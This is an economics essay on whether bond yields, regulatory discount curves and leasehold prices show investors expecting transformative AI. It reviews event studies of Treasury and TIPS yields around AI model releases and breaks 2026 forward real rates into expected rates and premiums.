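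### A price index that changes in 2030

Indexed gilts follow the Retail Prices Index (RPI), which overstates inflation, largely because of the way it averages individual prices. From February 2030, the UK's statistics authority will calculate RPI with the data and methods of CPIH, a version of the consumer price index that includes the housing costs of owner-occupiers. The government confirmed this in November 2020 and offered holders of indexed gilts no compensation.

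RPI inflation has typically been about one percentage point a year higher than CPIH inflation. Before the reform was in prospect, a quoted real yield of −1% therefore meant a return of about 0% after CPIH inflation. Today the extra point lasts only until 2030, so its effect on the average return depends on the maturity of the gilt:

| Gilt and date | Years with the extra point | Years to maturity | Add to the quoted real yield (points) |
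| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifty-year gilt, before the reform was in prospect | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 2073 gilt, at its launch in November 2021 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 0.16 |
| 2031 gilt, December 2026 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 2049 gilt, December 2026 | 3.2 | 22.8 | 0.14 |
| 2073 gilt, December 2026 | 3.2 | 46.3 | 0.07 |

The reform alone should therefore have raised the quoted yield on a fifty-year gilt by about 0.9 points, even with no change in the return investors required after CPIH inflation. The rise in quoted yields from 2015 to 2026 overstates the rise in real rates by roughly that much. Investors had discussed the flaws of RPI for years, so some of the adjustment probably came before the official confirmation. The reform explains very little of the −2.4% yield in 2021, which was still about −2.2% after CPIH inflation. Current forward rates for periods that begin after February 2030 need no correction,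 because RPI and CPIH inflation will be the same by then.

The reform also makes it easier to compare the real yields on nominal and indexed gilts. The Bank of England aims for consumer price inflation of 2%. If investors expect it to succeed, and expect CPIH inflation to be about the same, they should expect RPI inflation to average about 2.1% over the next fifty years. But fifty-year breakeven inflation was 3.39% at the end of March 2026. Subtracting 2.1% from the nominal yield of 4.89% gives a real yield of 2.8%, while indexed gilts yield 1.5%. This 1.3-point gap is about twice the 0.6-point range across the three explanations of the ten-year US yield.

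Investors may doubt that the Bank will keep meeting its target for fifty years, or they may, like pension schemes, pay heavily for protection against inflation.

### Rates that a regulator sets

European insurers also make promises that last longer than most bonds, and they have to report what those promises are worth today. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) publishes the interest rates they use. For the euro, these follow market rates for the first twenty years only. After this "last liquid point", forward rates move close to a fixed "ultimate forward rate" by year sixty (EIOPA, 2025).

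The ultimate forward rate has two parts:

**ultimate forward rate = average past real rate since 1961 + inflation target**

EIOPA's *Report on the calculation of the UFR for 2025* (2024) adds the average real rate across a group of countries, 1.20% after rounding, to the euro area's 2% inflation target, which gives 3.20%. The rate in use stayed at 3.30% because it changes only in steps of 0.15 points, and only when the calculated rate is at least that far away. The rate started at 4.2% in 2011, according to *Solvency II* (2026), a post by the insurance software company Addactis. EIOPA (2026) announced in March that the rate will still be 3.30% in 2027.

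This rate does not include investors' forecasts. Each new year is only one of more than sixty in the average, so if AI caused real rates to jump to 31% next year, the average would rise by less than half a point, and the rate in use would rise by 0.15 points a year. At sixty years, the official curve mostly reflects the average of interest rates since 1961, so it would show little sign of AI.

The regulator's choice partly reflects the market, since its rule for the euro depends on how many bonds remain beyond a given maturity. But EU lawmakers wrote the twenty-year cut-off and the forty-year approach into a directive as part of a political agreement, so the choice isn't a pure measure of liquidity.

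A technical change in 2025 gives more direct evidence of how fragile long rates are. The slope of the official curve beyond year twenty depended on the difference between the nineteen-year and twenty-year swap rates. As trading in the nineteen-year swap declined, the extrapolated rates became erratic, so EIOPA's *Updated technical RFR documentation applicable as of 30 June 2025* (2025) replaced that swap with the fifteen-year one. The slope now depends on the five-year forward rate between years fifteen and twenty, which small pricing errors distort much less than a one-year forward rate. Even in euro swaps, one of the world's largest markets, a one-year forward rate two decades out was too noisy to use.

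The rules can also influence market rates. An insurer that discounts a fifty-year promise at an official rate does little to stabilize its accounts by buying a fifty-year bond, because the bond's price moves with the market while the reported value of the promise does not. It has more reason to buy bonds that mature in about twenty years, because the whole official curve depends on market rates around that maturity.

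That incentive is about to change, because a new method applies from 30 January 2027, as EIOPA (2026) confirmed in May. d-fine's *Solvency II Review* (2026), a consultancy paper, explains that the extrapolation will start from an average of market forward rates, including some beyond twenty years, with more weight on the swaps that trade most. The ultimate forward rate must still have a weight of at least 77.5% for maturities more than forty years past the start of the extrapolation. If the ultimate forward rate were 3.3% and the market average 2.5%, the result at that distance would be about 0.775 × 3.3 + 0.225 × 2.5 = 3.1%.

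Long swap rates will then directly affect insurers' reported liabilities, so insurers may start hedging against changes in them. If euro rates at thirty to fifty years move in early 2027, the cause may be the new rules rather than a change in expected growth.

### Homes on century-long leases

Housing prices contain information about much more distant years than any bond. In Britain and Singapore, a buyer can own a home forever (a freehold) or prepay a lease for a fixed period, often 99 or 999 years. The difference in price between a freehold and a 100-year lease on an identical home is what buyers pay today to use the home from year 100 onward.

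Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, estimated this gap from records of home sales in both countries, using regressions that compare homes with similar characteristics. If rents grow at a constant rate g and buyers discount them at a constant rate r, then

**discount on a T-year lease = e^(−(r − g)T)**

Housing has returned about 6.5% a year on average, and rents have grown about 0.7% a year. If buyers used that return to discount distant rents, a 100-year lease would be only e^(−5.8), or 0.3%, cheaper than a freehold. The actual price discount was more than 10%. A price discount of 10% implies a discount rate of 3.0%, and one of 15% implies 2.6%. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues later put the rate at 2.6% for horizons beyond 100 years in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*.

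| Length of lease | Discount if r is 6.5% | Discount if r is 2.6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 years | 1.0% | 22% |
| 100 years | 0.3% | 15% |
| 150 years | 0.02% | 6% |
| 200 years | 0.001% | 2% |

Leases and freeholds also differ in other ways that could bias the estimate. The *Appendix to "Very Long-Run Discount Rates"* covers ground rents, service charges, limits on altering the property and the process for extending a lease. The first three make leases cheaper for reasons unrelated to the distant future, so the true discount rate would be higher than the estimate. The chance to extend a lease on favourable terms makes it more valuable, which has the opposite effect. Leases with more than 700 years left carry many of the same restrictions but expire too late for expiry to affect their price. They sold for about as much as freeholds, so the restrictions probably explain little of the price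 gap between shorter leases and freeholds.

Liu Haoming, Eric Fesselmeyer and colleagues also found low long-run discount rates when they compared 99-year leases, 999-year leases and freeholds in Singapore, according to *Low long-run discount rates imply premium placed on long-run assets* (2021).

Even a perfect estimate from leases would differ from the riskless real rate, because nobody knows what a London flat will rent for in 2130 and buyers presumably want compensation for that risk. The riskless rate could be well below 2.6%, depending on how rents vary with the economy. The estimate also averages over every year after the lease expires, so it can't isolate a decade. And it comes from prices paid by households, many of whom have to borrow to buy and can't easily bet against a price they think is wrong.

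A deeper problem for the AI test is that the lease discount depends only on r − g. Under the one-line formula with σ = 1, r = ρ + g. If AI raised the growth of consumption and rents from 2% to 30%, the discount rate would also rise by 28 points, and r − g would still equal ρ. Lease prices would therefore not change, even if buyers were certain of the boom.

Extinction risk is different because it is part of ρ. An annual risk of 1% would raise r − g from 1.9% to 2.9% and reduce the discount on a 100-year lease from 15% to 5.5%. The large discounts that Giglio and colleagues found are therefore hard to reconcile with buyers expecting an annual extinction risk that high. But those buyers bought before 2015, when few of them would have thought about AI.

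## What have real rates done around AI news?

If AI news changes the real rates that investors expect, bond yields should move when the news arrives. Economists test for this with event studies, which add up the changes in yields over a few days or weeks around news with a known date. Real yields have mostly fallen when leading AI labs released new models, whereas the argument from low rates predicts that good news about AI will raise them. Economists disagree about why yields fell.

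### Why a change is easier to measure than a level

The equation that splits up a forward rate also holds for changes:

**change in forward real rate = change in expected real short rate + change in real term premium + change in liquidity premium − change in convexity effect**

The liquidity premium on a TIPS, whether zero or 30 basis points, doesn't affect the change in its yield from Monday to Thursday if the premium is the same on both days. Slow drift hardly matters either, since a rise of 50 basis points over five years averages only about 0.1 basis points per three trading days.

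Premiums that move quickly don't cancel out. When stock prices plunge, investors often buy Treasuries for safety and push yields down within hours, and this can happen on days with AI news. AI news can also change the premiums directly. If a new model makes investors less sure about future growth, the convexity effect increases immediately, and distant forward rates fall even if the average expectation doesn't change.

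Other news also moves yields during the window. Christensen and Rudebusch give figures which imply that the ten-year TIPS yield typically moves by about 5 basis points a day. These moves build up over a longer window, although averaging across many releases reduces them:

| Length of window (trading days) | Typical change from other news, one window (basis points) | Typical error in the average of 30 windows (basis points) |
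| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 31 | 30 | 5.4 |
| 61 | 41 | 7.6 |

The table assumes that daily moves are independent and that windows don't overlap. An average change needs to be about twice the figure in the last column before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A fall of 10 basis points would therefore stand out over 3 days, be borderline over 31, and be hard to tell from noise over 61.

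### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major version of its main model. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025. The economists measured how zero-coupon yields from the Federal Reserve's fitted curves changed from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it.

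The study uses long windows because news about a model can leak before its release, and investors can take time to absorb it afterwards. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, for example. Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Over the longer window, nominal yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and TIPS yields fell too.

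Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800, so the average day falls in more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi handle this overlap with a regression that adds together the effects of all nearby releases. The method fully solves the problem only if every release affects yields in the same way, and they describe it as imperfect.

They used two main tests to find out whether the falls could be due to chance. The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and checks how often they produce an equally extreme change. It assumes that labs don't time their releases in response to each other, which is doubtful. In November 2025, for example, xAI and Google released Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a day apart.

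The time-shift test keeps the actual spacing between releases and shifts the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs many months of data after the last release, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Andrews and Farboodi tested 12 series (seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities). If these were independent, a 5% threshold would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The series move together, so the chance is smaller, but Andrews and Farboodi still corrected for it.

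They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They classed a release as "faster" if the crowd's median date for the first general AI system moved earlier in the 31 trading days around the release, and "slower" if it moved later. This gave 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones.

| p-values | Permutation, 15 days each side | Time-shift, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time-shift, 30 days each side |
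| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All releases, ten-year TIPS | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| All releases, 12 series, corrected | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Faster releases, ten-year TIPS | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Faster releases, 12 series, corrected | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Slower releases, ten-year TIPS | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Slower releases, 12 series, corrected | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

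The evidence is moderate for all releases together and fairly strong for the faster ones. Doubling the smaller corrected p-value gives a single p-value that covers both window lengths. For faster releases, it is 0.014 with the permutation test and 0.06 with the time-shift test, compared with 0.078 and 0.16 for all releases.

Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast date moved and by how far yields moved, because a significant fall in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. Over 31 days, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for the ten-year TIPS yield, so yields tended to fall most when the crowd brought its date forward most. This correlation remains significant after the correction, with a p-value of 0.003 across all series. Over 61 days the correlation was only 0.22, which could be due to chance.

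No single release drives the falls in yields, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Yields also fell around faster releases in each of the three periods the economists examined separately. At long maturities, the result stays significant after they control for surprises in economic data, expected stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

Yields fell when AI progress beat expectations but, oddly, didn't rise when it disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases may not have been bad news overall. Metaculus also asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and the crowd's probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around slower releases and 1.3 points around faster ones. By late 2023, however, that probability was consistently above 95% and had little room to rise, so almost all of this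 evidence comes from the first few releases.

### How large a change in beliefs?

To infer beliefs from the falls, Andrews and Farboodi used TIPS forward rates for periods that start ten years ahead and end no more than twenty years ahead. These periods cover much of the time that matters for the AI test. Around the average release, these forward rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates.

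If the cause was lower expected growth, and σ in the one-line formula is 2, expected annual growth fell by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points. If the cause was a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a post-scarcity economy, its yearly probability fell by 0.098 percentage points. Both calculations assume that the whole 0.098-point fall came from changed beliefs about AI, not from liquidity or a change in who wants to hold bonds.

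Forward rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon. More uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered them more at longer horizons, as the convexity effect does, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part. They also found that nominal Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS at long maturities, which a lower chance of extinction or post-scarcity can't explain by itself.

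Added up over 30 releases, the implied changes are 1.47 points in growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. The second figure is hard to believe, because the rough forward rate for years eleven to thirty was only about 1.5% in January 2023. Unless fears of an extreme outcome kept building between releases, AI must have been adding nearly three points to that rate, which would have been about −1.4% without it.

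Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, had already called the size of the effect in an earlier version of the study a puzzle. In that version, the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged only about 4.25%. Andrews and Farboodi accept that their estimates may seem surprisingly large.

### Does the fall survive after removing premiums?

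Christensen and Rudebusch used much shorter windows, from the day before an event to the day after. Their list of AI releases follows Andrews and Farboodi's up to September 2025, except that it corrects the date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 11 December 2024, seven weeks earlier. The list has 26 release dates, whose windows cover 75 trading days.

They added up the changes in expected real short rates five to ten years ahead, as estimated by their four term structure models. They then did the same for 52 dates with fiscal news and for Federal Reserve meetings. Each total runs from the model's lowest point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025:

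| Days included | Average of the four models (basis points) | Range across models (basis points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All days | +116 | 96 to 147 |
| Windows around AI releases | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Windows around fiscal news | +23 | 17 to 34 |
| Windows around Fed meetings | −23 | −39 to −6 |

If the three sets of windows never overlapped, expected real short rates rose by a total of 144 basis points on the days outside them, so the whole rise came on days with no major event of these kinds. The windows cover at most about a quarter of trading days since 2020.

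The fiscal total is probably too high, because Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately chose a broad list that includes official cost estimates, budget votes and election results. Even so, the average daily change in the fiscal windows is not statistically different from zero.

The Fed meetings are also included to test whether investors wait for the Fed to make sense of AI and fiscal news. Hillenbrand had earlier found that three-day windows around Fed meetings accounted for most of the fall in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021. Christensen and Rudebusch confirmed that estimates of r-star also fell around meetings before 2020. But when rates turned upward, none of the rise came around meetings.

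In the AI windows, the 5y5y TIPS forward rate fell by about 63 basis points in total. Lower expected short rates account for 23 to 35 basis points of this in the four models, or roughly 35% to 55% of the fall. The rest is the term premium and, in two of the models, the liquidity premium. PIMCO's estimate of about half comes from one of these models, so it adds little independent support. All these splits depend on each model's assumption about how persistent rates are.

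The statistical evidence for the fall in expected rates is fairly weak. For the model from 2010, the total change is −27 basis points, with a 95% band from about −54 to zero. Only one of the four models gives a result significant at the 5% level, and only barely. The economists tested eight series of yields and r-star estimates in the AI windows, so a correction like Andrews and Farboodi's would almost certainly leave none significant at that level.

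### Do open models have the opposite effect?

Both lists consist of closed models, which the labs keep on their own computers. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. His sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, including Meta's Llama models and models from the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The thirty-year nominal yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points in the 31 trading days around the release of a closed AI model, and rose by 11 to 15 around the release of an open one. Thirty-year TIPS yields moved less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points for closed models and rising by 7 to 9 for open ones. The average change in nominal yields across both kinds of release was close to zero.

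The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the rise around open releases. In some of Björkegren's checks, including one with much shorter windows, that rise is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The two groups also differ in other ways. For example, open models tend to be less capable. But when he split the releases by capability, or the open ones by whether a Chinese lab had made them, he found no meaningful difference in how yields moved.

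He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. They have since added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample. Yields still fell around releases that brought the date forward, but the result was less statistically significant.

The −28 basis points from Christensen and Rudebusch covers only closed AI releases. If open releases do raise yields, they could cancel most of that decline.

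### Long windows or short ones?

Christensen and Rudebusch object that long windows pick up unrelated economic news. Andrews and Farboodi control for some of that news, but the controls may be incomplete. Investors with money at stake also have good reason to work out quickly what a new model means.

Investors sometimes take more than a few days to react to AI news. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the chipmaker Nvidia's share price didn't plunge until 27 January, a fall that commentators attributed to R1. A three-day window around the release would have missed it. Short windows also miss anything that investors learn beforehand from leaks.

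| Study | AI releases | Window (trading days) | Rate measured | Average change per release (basis points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 closed | 61 | TIPS forward rates from year 10 | −9.8 |
| Björkegren | 24 closed | 31 | Thirty-year TIPS yield | −7 to −10 |
| Björkegren | 23 open | 31 | Thirty-year TIPS yield | +7 to +9 |
| Christensen and Rudebusch | 26 closed | 3 | 5y5y TIPS forward rate | −2.4 |
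| PIMCO | 43, including DeepSeek's | 1 | 5y5y real forward rate | −2.3 |
| *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* | 17 | 3 or 15 | Ten-year nominal yield | −6.6 or −9.0 |

The larger changes over longer windows could mean that investors react slowly, or that the longer windows include the effects of other news. In the last row, almost three-quarters of the fifteen-day fall came within three days, which suggests a fairly quick reaction. In Christensen and Rudebusch's figures, the three-day fall in the ten-year nominal yield is smaller, at about 3.8 basis points. The reaction may have weakened as releases became more frequent, but the two estimates also use different lists of releases.

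The five studies with similar findings for closed models mostly examine the same releases in the same bond market, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. If yields happened to fall for some other reason around a dozen of those dates, all five would be wrong in the same way. The three academic samples end in 2025, so they include no models released in 2026.

### The sell-off of November 2026

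By late 2026, the ten-year nominal yield had risen by more than a percentage point during the year and reached a 24-year high (Ma, 2026, *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*). Some on Wall Street blamed technology companies, whose bond sales to pay for data centers compete with Treasuries for buyers. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through higher growth expectations (The News International, 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*).

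On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states backed nearly all of the many local measures to restrict data centers. Two days later, the S&P 500 fell by 4.36% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq by 5.52%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026).

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treated the sell-off as a natural experiment. He reasoned that if the AI boom had pushed long-term yields up, a threat to the boom should bring them down. Two-year and ten-year nominal yields fell that week, but the ten-year forward rate starting ten years ahead did not. He concluded that investors were demanding a higher premium because of US government debt, not AI.

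Brooks also looked at the jobs report of 6 November. Employers had added 165,000 jobs when forecasters expected 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by 5 basis points, more than it usually does after such a surprise. He argued that if growth depended heavily on AI, investors who had just watched AI stocks plunge should have reacted less than usual.

His evidence counts against the idea that data-center borrowing is driving up long-term yields, but it is a much weaker test of whether investors expect transformative AI. Limits on building data centers might delay AI by a few years without changing what investors expect of the 2040s. The forward rate is also nominal, so expected inflation and the inflation risk premium can move it. The forward rate equals twice the twenty-year yield minus the ten-year yield, so it stays flat whenever the twenty-year yield falls by half as much as the ten-year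 yield. Investors buying bonds for safety could cause this if they preferred shorter bonds.

The election had other consequences too. Brent crude fell nearly 9% on 4 November, partly because investors thought a Democratic Congress might push to end the war with Iran. The result may also have changed investors' expectations about taxes and spending.

Other sell-offs in the same weeks point to different conclusions. On 15 October, during what Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, called an AI scare, the ten-year nominal yield fell by 9 basis points and the thirty-year yield by 10, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. If we treat these as zero-coupon yields, the forward rate for years 10 to 30 fell by (30 × 10 − 10 × 9) / 20 = 10.5 basis points. By Brooks's reasoning, this fall is evidence that AI is a cause of high long-term yields.

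On 12 November, technology stocks fell again, but this time yields rose. The ten-year nominal yield was up 11 basis points that morning because strong inflation data had made investors expect more Fed rate increases, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). The ten-year real yield rose 0.28 percentage points in the week after 6 November, far more than a typical model release has moved it.

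The long-term forward rate fell during one of these three drops in AI stocks, did not change during another, and probably rose during the third, judging by the ten-year yield. A useful test would need many such episodes and use TIPS forward rates instead of nominal ones.

### Why might good AI news lower real rates?

Stock returns around model releases are evidence against the simplest explanation for the falls in real rates, which is that the models disappointed investors and led them to expect less growth. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the shares that usually move most with AI stocks against those that move least. Over three days around 29 releases from leading labs, the most exposed shares did better by about 1.1%, compared with 0.3% around 36 releases from other providers. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's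 shares, but they looked at the level of prices over 61 days, where a 1% gain would be hard to see.

Good AI news could still lower real rates by increasing precautionary saving, shifting wealth towards savers and owners of risky assets, or making US government debt safer. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down inflation, which could also let the Fed keep real rates lower for some time.

Björkegren's results may help to choose between these explanations. If AI news affects yields only by raising expected growth, open and closed models should move yields in the same direction. If the effect depends on who gains from AI, they could move yields in opposite directions, since closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies while open ones spread the benefits and encourage more firms to invest. But Maresca's model of such wealth shifts predicts only a muted fall in yields, according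 to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. That fits a few basis points per release better than a cumulative fall of 1.5 percentage points.

Christensen and Rudebusch found no support in saving rates or professional inflation forecasts for any of the explanations they considered.

### A surprise is not a level

An event study measures only how far a release differed from what investors already expected. Suppose investors see an 80% chance that AI will raise the real short rate of the 2040s from 2% to 4%. The expected rate is then 3.6%, of which AI accounts for 1.6 points. If a mildly disappointing release lowers the chance to 70%, the expected rate falls to 3.4%. The event study records a change of −0.2 points, although AI still adds 1.4 points to the expected rate.

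A total of −28 basis points is therefore compatible with investors expecting AI to raise real rates a lot, or not at all. Steady progress that everyone foresees produces no surprise on release days, however much it affects the level of real rates. Investors also learn about AI from company earnings, rumors and watching people adopt it, and economists can't list dates for any of this. Some of the 144 basis points that accumulated on other days could reflect this learning, but the event studies can't show how much.

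## What can today's yields say about real rates in the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s?

The calculation here uses Treasury's real par yields for 2 December 2026, which the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists at five maturities. The Fed's fitted zero-coupon curve stops at twenty years, so it is simpler to convert par yields at every maturity the same way. The conversion assumes a constant forward rate between adjacent listed maturities and also uses the seven-year yield of 2.81%.

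| Maturity | Par real yield | Zero-coupon real yield | Price of one real dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 2.72% | 2.72% | 87.4 cents |
| 10 years | 2.91% | 2.93% | 74.8 cents |
| 20 years | 3.14% | 3.19% | 53.1 cents |
| 30 years | 3.28% | 3.38% | 36.6 cents |

The forward rates follow from the third column. Each period begins and ends in December:

- 2031–36: (10 × 2.93 − 5 × 2.72) / 5 = **3.14%**
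- 2036–46: (20 × 3.19 − 10 × 2.93) / 10 = **3.45%**
- 2046–56: (30 × 3.38 − 20 × 3.19) / 10 = **3.76%**

Independent errors of five basis points in the yields would typically move these rates by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the corrections that follow.

### From forward rates to expected rates

To get the expected real short rate, we subtract the liquidity premium and the real term premium and add back the convexity effect. Each has a low and a high value:

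| Percentage points | 2031–36 | 2036–46 | 2046–56 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward real rate | 3.14 | 3.45 | 3.76 |
| Liquidity premium | 0 to 0.30 (estimate) | 0 to 0.50 (assumption) | 0 to 0.70 (assumption) |
| Real term premium | 0 to 1.50 (part estimate) | −0.50 to 2.00 (assumption) | −0.50 to 2.00 (assumption) |
| Convexity effect | 0.03 to 0.07 (assumption) | 0.05 to 0.29 (assumption) | 0.05 to 0.79 (assumption) |
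| **Expected real short rate** | **1.37 to 3.21** | **1.00 to 4.24** | **1.11 to 5.05** |

The low end for 2031–36, for example, is 3.14 − 0.30 − 1.50 + 0.03 = 1.37%.

The liquidity premium of 0.30 points is the usual calm-market estimate for ten-year TIPS. No comparable estimates exist for longer maturities, so the table uses assumed yield premiums of 0.40 points at twenty years and 0.50 at thirty. These imply premiums of 0.50 points in the forward rate for years 10 to 20 and 0.70 in the rate for years 20 to 30.

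The high term premium for 2031–36 comes from the four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use, in which premiums in the 5y5y forward rate rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points between January 2020 and September 2025. If those premiums were near zero at the start of 2020, a term premium of 1.50 plus a liquidity premium of 0.30 gives a total of 1.80, slightly above the models' range. The table calls the figure only part estimate because it depends on that assumption about 2020.

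The low value for the term premium, zero, is meant for readers who suspect that the models misclassify beliefs about AI as term premium, as they would in a peso problem. After 2036 the premium could be negative, because bonds might insure their holders against disappointing AI, and no published estimate rules this out.

The convexity figures assume that the short rate typically changes by half a percentage point a year. The low values use a persistence of 0.85 and the high ones a random walk. If rates return quickly to their mean, the convexity effect is small and a model will attribute most of a high forward rate to the term premium, which gives the low end of each range. If shocks last, the convexity effect is large and the model will attribute most of the forward rate to expected short rates, which gives the high end. Each end therefore reflects a fairly coherent view of how interest rates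 behave.

These ranges are not confidence bands. An economist who trusted one of the four models would choose a much narrower range for 2031–36. Published model output gives almost no guidance for the two later decades. The low ends of the ranges for those decades happen to be close to 1.1%, the smallest of the models' assumed long-run means.

### The same decades in Britain

British yields offer a partial check. Cbonds' *UK Implied Real Spot Curve 25Y* lists zero-coupon real yields on gilts for 16 November 2026, at every maturity from three to forty years. The American ten-year real yield was almost the same that day as on 2 December, so the two-week difference probably matters little. The yields were 1.59% at five years, 2.16% at ten, 2.59% at twenty, 2.52% at thirty and 2.18% at forty. The forward rates are then:

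| Period | United States | Britain | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2031–36 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 0.4 |
| 2036–46 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.4 |
| 2046–56 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| 2056–66 | No TIPS | 1.2% | – |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates.)

The curve in the Bank of England's *Yield curves* also ends at forty years, because the gaps between maturities are wider for longer gilts. The Bank warns that the switch from RPI to CPIH methods in February 2030 is likely to affect how well its real curve fits around that date. The British rate for 2031–36 starts less than two years after the switch, so it is less reliable than the one for 2036–46.

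AI that raised growth enough to matter for this test would presumably do so in both countries. Yet bond prices imply a real rate for 2046–56 that is 1.4 points higher in America than in Britain. The gap would make sense if investors expected sterling to gain 1.4% a year against the dollar, after inflation, throughout the decade, but it is hard to think why they would. More likely reasons are British pension schemes' demand for long gilts and concern about American public debt, neither of which has to do with expected short rates. The gap therefore suggests that one or both markets do contain premiums of a point or more, as the table allows.

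### How much belief in AI could these ranges hide?

Suppose investors see some chance that AI will arrive at the end of 2036 and raise the real short rate by ten percentage points for good. Under the one-line formula with σ at 1, that is growth of about 12% a year instead of 2%. If the probability is p, the expected rate rises by 10p points in every later year. The convexity effect makes the forward rate rise by less. Averaged over the first ten years after the jump, the addition is

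**added to the forward rate = −ln(1 − p + p × e^(−1)) / 10**

With p at 10%, the bracket is 0.937, so the addition is 0.65 points a year.

| Probability of the jump | Added to the expected rate | Added to the 2036–46 forward | Added to the forward at the end of 2046 | Added to the 2046–56 forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

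A 10% chance adds one point to the expected rate, which is about how far apart the four models are even at the horizon where they work best. It adds a quarter of a point to the forward rate for 2046–56, and a slightly higher liquidity premium could account for that. A 30% chance adds 2.1 points in the first decade. We could detect that if we knew the premiums, but the range for 2036–46 is 3.2 points wide. Only a 50% chance adds more than the width of the range.

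We can also ask how large the probability could be before it contradicted the yields. That requires a guess about what real rates would be without AI. The published models' long-run means run from 1.1% to 2.1%, so those will do. The top of the range for 2036–46 is 4.24%. If the rate without AI is 1.1%, at most 3.14 points are left for AI, and the formula gives a probability of 43%. The same calculation for other dates uses the first period after each jump:

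| Date of a possible ten-point jump | Largest probability if the rate without AI is 1.1% | If it is 2.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2031 | 25% | 14% |
| End of 2036 | 43% | 30% |
| End of 2046 | 52% | 40% |

These probabilities are upper bounds that apply only if the premiums are at their lowest and the convexity effect is at its highest. If the premiums are at their highest, no part of the yields is left to attribute to AI in any of the three periods, so a probability of zero is also consistent with the same yields.

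If the boom were more extreme, with a jump of thirty points instead of ten at the end of 2036, the ceiling would fall only from 43% to 28%.

Now suppose that the date is unknown and that the ten-point jump has a 4% chance of happening each year if it hasn't yet happened, which makes it 70% likely by 2056. The forward rates would be higher by roughly 1.9 points in 2031–36, 2.8 in 2036–46 and 3.4 in 2046–56. Added to a 1.1% rate without AI, these give 3.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%, all within the ranges. Current bond prices are therefore consistent with investors thinking transformative AI more likely than not within thirty years, if premiums are small, and with investors ignoring AI entirely, if premiums are larger.

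The yields are evidence against being confident that the jump will come early. An even chance of the jump by the end of 2031 would add about 4.4 percentage points to the forward rate for 2031–36. To match today's yields, real short rates without AI would then have to be below −1% in those years, even with no term or liquidity premium.

### Why did long real yields rise in 2026?

The level of real rates is ambiguous, but the way the 2026 rise differed across maturities rules out some explanations. The five-year real yield rose 1.25 points, from 1.47% on 31 December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 5-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), to 2.72% on 2 December 2026. The thirty-year real yield has risen 0.70 points from its December 2025 average of 2.58% in FRED. Together these imply that the real rate for years five to thirty rose by roughly 0.55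 points, from about 2.9% to 3.5%. More than half of the increase in the thirty-year yield appears to come from those later years, but only because they make up most of the bond's term, and the average rate for the first five years rose more than twice as much.

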